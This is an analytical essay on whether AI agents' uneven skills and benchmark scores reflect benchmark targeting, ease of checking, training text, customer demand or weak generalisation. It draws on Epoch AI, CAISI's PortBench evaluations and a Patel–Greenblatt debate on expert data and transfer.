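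*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025), the CLEAR paper, does not measure such a gap. Mehta ran six agents on 300 business tasks he had assembled for the study. The paper mentions the 37% only as an earlier result, from an AWS report that it cites under the wrong authors' names. That report, *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Shu, Das and colleagues, 2024), contains no production data either.

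Shu and colleagues compared a team of cooperating agents with a single agent that had all the team's tools. They used 30 invented scenarios in each of three fields. One language model played the customer, another simulated the tools' responses, and a third judged the result. In software development, the team succeeded in 90% of the scenarios and the single agent in 53%. This difference of 37 percentage points, or 11 of the 30 scenarios, is the source of the number. The difference was 30 points in travel planning and 10 in mortgage finance. The team's and the single agent's results come from the same simulated test, so they don't measure how an agent's performance changes when a company puts it to work.

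Mehta's own experiment measured how consistent agents are. The most accurate general-purpose agent without a self-correction loop succeeded in 72.3% of single attempts, and its rate of eight successes in a row was 58.3%. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that rate would be only about 7% (0.723⁸). Agents evidently solve some tasks almost every time and fail others almost every time. A company that can identify the tasks an agent solves reliably can give it only those, and so get more from it than its average score suggests.

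The CLEAR paper also claims that its combined measure of cost, speed, accuracy, safety and consistency predicts success in production better than accuracy alone, with a correlation of 0.83 compared with 0.41. "Production success" here means ratings by 15 specialists, who judged on a five-point scale how ready the agents seemed for use. Mehta did not deploy the agents or follow up any that companies had deployed. The specialists said they valued consistency most, so the paper is better evidence of what buyers look for than of how agents perform once bought.

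### Overstated scores or slow adoption?

If agents can do more than companies have so far used them for, their benefits should grow as people learn to use them. Economists often compare AI with the computers that companies bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which raised productivity only after companies had reorganised their work and trained their staff. A study by He and colleagues found a similar pattern. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing, reaching 1.51 times its earlier level after three months, 1.55 times after six and 1.99 times after nine.

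Three stronger Claude models also came out during those months, so part of the growth may be due to better tools. To separate the two causes, He and colleagues looked for a jump in output after each release. They found jumps, but also one just as large after a made-up release date in August 2025, when no new model had appeared. With this method, they evidently couldn't distinguish the effect of a better model from the general upward trend.

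Comparing developers within the same month is more informative, because they all had access to the same models. Those who had used AI more up to that point produced more relative to their own earlier output, which favours the idea that people learn to use it better. But developers also use AI more when they have a busy month, so the higher output might have caused the greater use.

Slow adoption is a poor explanation for the interventions at OpenAI. Its researchers know the models as well as anyone, use them daily and can spend thousands of dollars a day on them, yet they still had to step in on most of the longer tasks that succeeded. Inexperience can't explain the freelance results either. The Center for AI Safety gave the agents up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise their work, and the agents still failed to match the professional on more than four projects in five.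 Clients could not make those deliverables acceptable by reorganising their businesses.

Slow adoption is a more plausible explanation for the loss between code and releases. A company can redesign how it reviews, tests and publishes software, and the one that He and colleagues studied had begun letting AI tools approve some changes. That helps only if the tools catch what a human reviewer would have caught. The automatic judge in the freelance tests accepted more than twice as many deliverables as people did, so a company that replaces human review with AI approval may increase its releases faster than the amount of software worth releasing.

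## Do uneven skills reflect the choice of benchmarks?

An agent can do expert-level work on one task and fail at another that most people find simple. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call such models jagged. Company records show where agents fall short, but not why they do well on some tasks and poorly on others. Training toward benchmarks is one of at least five possible reasons.

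### Five explanations and what they predict

Sutskever and Karpathy both suspected that developers build training tasks like those in prominent benchmarks. Another possibility is that developers train agents on any task whose result a program can easily check, whether or not a prominent benchmark covers it. Agents would then be good at checkable work in general.

Training text could also explain the uneven skills. Before any reinforcement learning begins, a model is trained on far more text about Python than about repairing lifts. Patel compared this to getting the over-practised student's 10,000 hours of practice without the effort. Sutskever replied that it is hard to tell how a model relies on this text, and therefore whether a mistake happened because the text gave it too little support.

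Developers may also work first on the skills that customers pay for, especially programming. Finally, models may generalise weakly, so that they improve mainly at tasks similar to those they were trained on.

| Explanation | Where agents should be strong | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark targeting | On famous tests, much more than on equally hard private ones | Equal gains on private tests of the same kind |
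| Cheap checking | On any work that a program can mark | Equal gains on work that only people can judge |
| Rich training text | In fields with plenty of good public writing | Large gains in fields with little public writing |
| Customer demand | On work that customers pay most for | Large gains on skills that few customers want |
| Weak generalisation | Close to the training tasks, with sharp drops elsewhere | Large gains far from anything in training |

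The predictions can differ for COBOL, an old programming language that many banks still use. Most COBOL programs are private, so models have trained on little of it, and no headline benchmark focuses on it. But banks would pay well for help, and a program can check whether a rewritten routine gives the same output as the old one. Agents should therefore become good at COBOL if their skills follow customer demand and ease of checking, but lag if their skills follow benchmark targets and the supply of training text.

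Weak generalisation doesn't predict which skills will be strong, but the other explanations depend on it, because the choice of training tasks would have little effect on the relative strengths of a model that generalised well. In the transfer experiments, gains were broad among command-line tasks and narrow among simple games.

### Why benchmark targeting and cheap checking look alike

As Karpathy pointed out, benchmarks and training environments both need an automatic grader that takes few resources to run. Nearly every famous agent benchmark therefore consists of work that is also easy to train on, so both explanations predict a high SWE-bench score.

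The two can also reinforce each other. People build a benchmark for a field where work is easy to check, the benchmark becomes well known, and developers then make more training tasks for that field. Someone who looked only at the finished models couldn't tell which came first.

The difference still matters to anyone who uses the scores. If developers mainly target famous tests, a new private test with an automatic grader would accurately measure an agent's ability. If they train on everything a program can grade, the agent would do well on the private test too, and its score would still exaggerate how well it handles work that can't be graded automatically.

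Tests that are famous but hard to check, or easy to check but not famous, can help show whether fame or easy checking drives progress. The Remote Labor Index is famous, but people grade it, so if easy checking drives progress, its scores should rise slowly. Its best score rose quickly from a very low start, but better harnesses and Scale's training data may account for some of the growth, so the result doesn't clearly favour either explanation. Private tests with automatic graders are easier to interpret because researchers can compare them with public tests of the same kind.

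### A matched comparison

Suppose researchers build a private benchmark with the same kind of projects, issues and hidden tests as a famous public one. They check that an older model scores the same on both, then test a newer model. These numbers are invented:

| Test | Older model (%) | Newer model (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous public benchmark | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Matched private benchmark | 40 | 52 | 12 |
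| Similar work that only people can judge | 40 | 45 | 5 |

The newer model gained 30 points on the famous benchmark and 12 on tasks its developer could not have aimed at, so 12 of the 30 points reflect general improvement and the other 18 are specific to the benchmark. Those 18 points could come from memorised answers, from training tasks that copy the benchmark's style, or from a harness tuned to it.

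"General" here means only that the gain carries over to private tasks with the same kind of grader. The last row of the table helps separate two explanations, benchmark targeting and ease of checking. When people judge similar work, the gain is 5 points, so 7 of the 12 general points would be limited to work that a program can mark. If ease of checking were the whole explanation, the first two rows would show equal gains and the last row would show almost none.

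Several things could make the comparison misleading, most obviously a private test that isn't really matched to the public one. Moving from 40% to 70% on the public test multiplies a model's odds of success by 3.5, from 2:3 to 7:3. If the private tasks were harder and the older model solved only 15% of them, the same improvement in odds would give the newer model 38%. The gain would be 23 points instead of 30, even though the improvement isn't specific to the public test.

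The older model may also have memorised some public answers. Part of its 40% on the famous benchmark would then be specific to that benchmark, and the comparison would measure only how much that part had grown.

Private tests are often small, too. With 100 tasks and independent runs, the 95% interval for the 12-point gain is about −2 to 26, so the general part could be anywhere from none to most of the 30 points. Measuring the split well would take several hundred tasks or many pairs of models.

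A private test can also leak. Researchers usually test a commercial model by sending tasks to the company's servers, so the company could in principle see them. The company may also have bought similar private tasks from a supplier, which would raise the model's score on the private test even if the company had never seen that test.

Nobody has published the complete comparison with all three kinds of test. The available evidence covers parts of it.

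### How scores on different benchmarks move together

Models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others, which might not happen if developers trained each skill separately. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks rank the models in exactly the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

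Narrow training alone doesn't easily explain the small difference between 0.79 and 0.68. If practising coding tasks improved only coding, a developer's coding scores shouldn't predict its position on mathematics tests as well as they do.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied psychologists' methods for studying general intelligence to AI models, treating the models as test-takers. Scores on the eight benchmarks were positively correlated in all 28 pairs. Psychologists find the same pattern in people, who tend to do well on one mental test if they do well on others.

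Release dates make these correlations hard to interpret. Suppose developers improved chess and translation through separate work and made some progress on each every year. Five models released a year apart would then rank in the same order on both tests, a perfect correlation between unrelated skills. Epoch AI warns about this, since some of its benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and also warns that the correlations rest on few models. Comparing models from the same few months would remove most of the effect of time, but would leave even fewer models.

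Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for patterns that remain in benchmark scores after the common trend is removed. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then repeats this for sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The largest component captured about half the variation, and the benchmarks that contributed most to it all had positive weights, so it looks like overall ability.

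The next component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Its weights were positive for tests of agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative for tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. This matches Anthropic's known emphasis on coding agents, so a company's priorities seem to affect its models' skills.

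The mark doesn't show what those priorities were. Anthropic could have been trying to raise its agent benchmark scores or serving customers who wanted coding agents, and the scores would look the same. The analysis also filled in missing scores by averaging the results of similar models, which probably makes models look more alike than they are and could hide other specialities.

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs every task, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Epoch AI treats the pattern left over in the scores as a little evidence for the contingent world, because a company that had invested heavily in agents did not also get exceptional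 performance in mathematics.

The contingent world fits benchmark targeting well if developers target many benchmarks. When Google released Gemini 3, it published a table of nineteen tests on which the model led. If a company trained for all nineteen, its scores would rise together, even if training for one test did not help on the others.

### The steady rise of the Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, in nearly a straight line. Over the period it covers, the best score among models that don't reason step by step before answering rose by only 6 points a year.

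OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The index consists mostly of checkable tests, so we would expect its faster rise if models improve most at skills that are easy to check. A real jump in general ability would also produce that rise.

Epoch AI's index can't show whether uneven skills reflect the choice of benchmarks, because Epoch AI chose its benchmarks partly for their popularity, and developers have most reason to target widely used tests. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists "widely used" among its criteria, along with diversity, economic value and room for improvement. The index draws on 59 benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, and covers 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

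The index also cannot distinguish a weakness that all models share from a difficult test, because Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the models' own results. Suppose every current model scores 10% on a new test because none has practised that kind of task. The index will treat the test as very hard, and no model's rating will fall. The index does reflect a weakness when one model is worse than its rivals at something.

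A small share of the index's 59 benchmarks are ones that developers had little reason to target, including a board game called Earthborne Rangers.

### First scores on new and unfamiliar tests

Developers have the least opportunity to train toward a benchmark when it first appears. If they mainly train toward famous benchmarks, models should do poorly on a new one at first, and later models should improve on it faster than their results elsewhere would predict. If training carries over well to new tasks, the first scores should already be about as good as the models' general ability suggests.

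In MirrorCode, a benchmark Epoch AI built with METR, agents rebuild real programs from scratch. Some of the programs are tens of thousands of lines long, and the agents may work for weeks. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the best model scored 56% shortly after the benchmark launched in June 2026. Agents had evidently learned skills that carried over to much bigger projects than the bug repairs in SWE-bench. This is evidence against the explanation that uneven skills come from targeting narrow benchmarks. It doesn't count against the explanation that agents do best at work that is easy to check, because a rebuilt program can still be checked. No matched public test exists to show what the model would have scored if its developer had prepared for it.

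Earthborne Rangers is a better test of weak generalisation because few people have written about it and companies have little reason to train on it. It is a card game in which a player explores a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models played the opening part of the game up to 30 times and kept notes. Their scores stayed flat, far below that of an experienced human, who had completed 20 objectives.

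In this game a player's deck is also her health, so good players avoid losing cards to fatigue. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. The models also kept choosing the same few decks, although the best deck may score twice as high as the worst. Even a guide written by an experienced player helped them complete only 2 to 3.5 more objectives.

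Epoch AI concluded that AI systems remain fairly limited by the kinds of task they practised in training. It thought focused training would plausibly help and that companies probably hadn't tried it. That is a reasonable guess about why the models failed, but the results don't establish it. The models might also have failed because they are bad at keeping track of a very long game, which more practice at other games might not fix. Epoch AI still expected them to beat many human beginners on their first attempts.

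Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that, since the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, the best models have scored above the median human on average and occasionally matched the top human. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives when it had ten playthroughs instead of two, whereas earlier models had gained nothing from practice.

So a skill that developers had no obvious reason to train improved a great deal within about three months of the first scores. That favours general improvement, but there are reasons for caution:

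- Part of Astra's jump came from one card that lets a player avoid most of the game's travel and fatigue. The best human player used it too. Epoch AI has since banned the card, because it wanted to measure skill at the whole game.
- Epoch AI changed its scoring in July, from the average of a model's last playthroughs to the better of the last two, and later clarified the instructions. Older and newer scores aren't fully comparable.
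- The human comparison comes from 13 people whom the benchmark's creators found through their own networks.
- Developers could have seen the benchmark from July onwards. Training for it in two months is possible, though nothing public suggests that OpenAI did.

Developers have also been training agents to work for longer and keep better notes, because customers want agents that can handle long jobs. Those skills would help with this game even without any training on games. In that case, the improvement would be evidence that developers train agents for what customers want and that the resulting skills transfer reasonably well.

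### Independent tests that developers couldn't see

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the most direct evidence on unpublished tests. In its private benchmark, PortBench, an agent has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language, and hidden tests check the result. CAISI (2026) used PortBench in an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

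On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, its model looked about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out about two months earlier. On CAISI's own tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones the model did badly on.

DeepSeek's six-month gap could come from training toward the benchmarks it reported, but a developer can produce the same gap just by choosing which results to publish. A model will do better on some tests than on others, and a report that includes mostly the better results makes it look stronger. DeepSeek also lagged on CTF-Archive, a public set of cybersecurity challenges, so its weak results weren't limited to private tests.

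The gap also doesn't suggest that DeepSeek misreported anything. CAISI reproduced the company's score on GPQA Diamond, a public test of graduate-level science. Epoch AI has also rerun that test on models from a range of developers, and its scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen 3 and Mistral Large differed from the companies' own by 0.4 to 2.7 points, some higher and some lower.

The clearest comparison is between the well-known SWE-bench Verified and the lesser-known PortBench. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) adds more models. The table combines the results of both evaluations.

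| Model | SWE-bench Verified (%) | PortBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73 | 41 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74 | 44 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79 | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87 | 61 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 90 | 80 |

Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. It scores within a few points of Opus 4.6 on the public test but 18 points below it on the private one. Similarly, DeepSeek V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified but by 34 on PortBench.

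These differences don't prove that Chinese developers targeted the public test, because GPT-5.4 mini, a small model from OpenAI, has almost the same pair of scores. The simplest explanation is that SWE-bench Verified separates models poorly. Most of its tasks are easy enough for weaker models to solve too, and its faulty tasks limit the best models' scores. PortBench tasks require more work, and the same models' scores are further apart on it. The two benchmarks also rank the seven models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

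Two models do seem to differ for some other reason. Claude Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public test but loses to it by 17 on the private one. If ability were a single scale, the same model would lead on both tests, however difficult they were. Anthropic might have trained more on tasks like those in SWE-bench, Claude might remember more of them, or GPT-5.5 might be better at translating programs between languages. SWE-bench Verified contains only Python, so it doesn't test translation.

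PortBench is not a matched private test like the one in the invented example, because it measures a different job, awards partial credit for each hidden test passed, and gives agents twice the budget. CAISI hasn't published the tasks, which keeps them out of training data but also stops others from checking them. The secret tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are designed to mirror its public ones, so they would be a closer match.

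CAISI's results are evidence that customer demand does not fully explain the uneven skills. All the models in its two evaluations score at least 87% on its graduate-level science questions and at least 90% on problems from school mathematics contests. Few customers pay for contest answers, whereas many companies would pay to have old software rewritten in another programming language, which several models do badly. The other explanations all predict that models will be good at contest mathematics, because it is famous, easy to check and well covered by public text.

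### Does progress depend on expert-built data?

The explanations also imply different futures. If agents are good only at what developers train them on, each new skill will need new training tasks and someone to supply the expertise. Patel debates this point with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, a discussion of whether AI systems that could do AI research would rapidly produce far more capable successors.

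Patel doubted that uneven skills reflect the choice of benchmarks, because he thinks human expertise underlies most recent progress. He said that since GPT-3.5, an industry worth tens of billions of dollars has collected experts' judgments in the form of training environments and worked examples. He believes that making models good at coding would have been very difficult in 2022 without this data, and that the same would be true of running a chip factory or passing a bill in Congress without equivalent data.

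Greenblatt thought expert labour had mattered much less. In his view, training environments have improved since 2024 mainly because developers know better which ones to make and because AI systems now do much of the building. He said it would not have made a huge difference if developers had gone without the last two doublings of expert data.

Patel pointed to prices as evidence. *Business Insider* had just reported that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize, a company that makes training environments. Greenblatt replied that the leading companies spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on computing as on data, so by the same reasoning computing matters more. Patel answered that oil is only 1.5% of the economy, yet the economy would stop without it.

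Patel and Greenblatt can both be right, because Patel argues that some expert data is indispensable, while Greenblatt argues that more of it adds little. Neither the price of one supplier nor the split in spending shows how much a model would improve with twice as many expert-made tasks.

For coding, the open projects offer some support for each side. Training on SWE-smith's cheap, automatically planted bugs made a model much better at fixing bugs, although a stronger model had to supply the solutions. Training on Surge AI's expert-written tasks improved a much more capable model, but the company didn't compare these tasks with cheaper ones.

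Patel and Greenblatt described experiments that would test their disagreement. Patel was working with a student to train models using today's methods on data from each year since 2019, and using each year's methods on today's data. Greenblatt objected that better data often comes from better filtering of web text, which he counts as an improvement in method because it needs few experts. He would prefer to finish training the same model in two ways, one using current methods with very little expert data and the other using 2024 methods with a great deal of it. He expected current methods to do quite well.

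### How far trained skills carry over

Greenblatt also expects more transfer than Patel does. He guessed that randomly chosen training environments for Claude Mythos would look very different from what its customers use it for, and that the model can do their tasks because of transfer and a small amount of realistic data. If he is right, models generalise better than Sutskever thinks. But Greenblatt offered this as a bet, and outsiders can't inspect the environments to check it.

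His main argument is that developers could train a model to learn on the job by putting it in a very wide range of environments where it has to work out its situation, cope with limited resources and recover from mistakes. Such a model wouldn't need to know in advance how a particular chip factory works, because it could learn that once it was there. For example, he estimated that a current model can learn as much about an unfamiliar code base in an hour as a person would in a few weeks, though much less than someone who has worked on it for two years. Models from early 2025 could match perhaps a day of human familiarity.

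Patel countered that even very clever people are ineffective in fields they don't know, giving the example of a bright new graduate put in charge of negotiations with Iran. Greenblatt thought that a fast learner with time to practise and talk to people would do a decent job, because most fields are fairly shallow. Patel then said that they really disagreed about how well skill at checkable tasks carries over to something like persuading a president.

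Greenblatt's evidence is that models have improved at almost everything since GPT-4, including work that is hard to check, such as writing essays. This fits his view, but also the other views. Over the same years, developers trained on more text, bought rubrics from professionals and collected feedback from users. Models could have improved at essays because they were trained directly on essays, with very little carried over from code. To support his claim, he would need to point to a skill that improved without such training, and outsiders don't know which skills those are.

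The two accounts imply different costs for the remedy Patel had raised with Sutskever, which was to keep widening the set of environments. On Greenblatt's account this is cheap, since AI systems can build many of the environments, but on Patel's later account it is expensive because each new field needs its own experts.

Patel also sees a limit to how far the set can grow. A developer can put a programming task inside a container and run it thousands of times, but can't do the same with a trade negotiation or a year of running a business. The developer also couldn't easily find out, before releasing the model, whether training had carried over to such jobs. Greenblatt suggested holding some environments back to measure transfer, and testing models on real tasks that last a few days. Success over a few days might not predict success over a year, as he partly acknowledged.

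He also replied that the missing skills may not matter much. If AI systems became extremely good at research on chips, robots and AI itself, he argued, they could transform the world without being good at politics. Patel compared such systems to a visitor to the 18th century who can build steamships and machine guns but has no idea how to behave in Parliament.

That reply applies to how much AI could change the economy, but it doesn't help an employer whose work depends largely on skills that are hard to train, such as dealing with clients. Even in AI research, Greenblatt expects the hardest part to be decisions about very large experiments, because a laboratory gets only a few tries at each. His argument therefore still depends on some skill carrying over from the many small experiments that a program can grade to the few large ones that nobody can repeat thousands of times.
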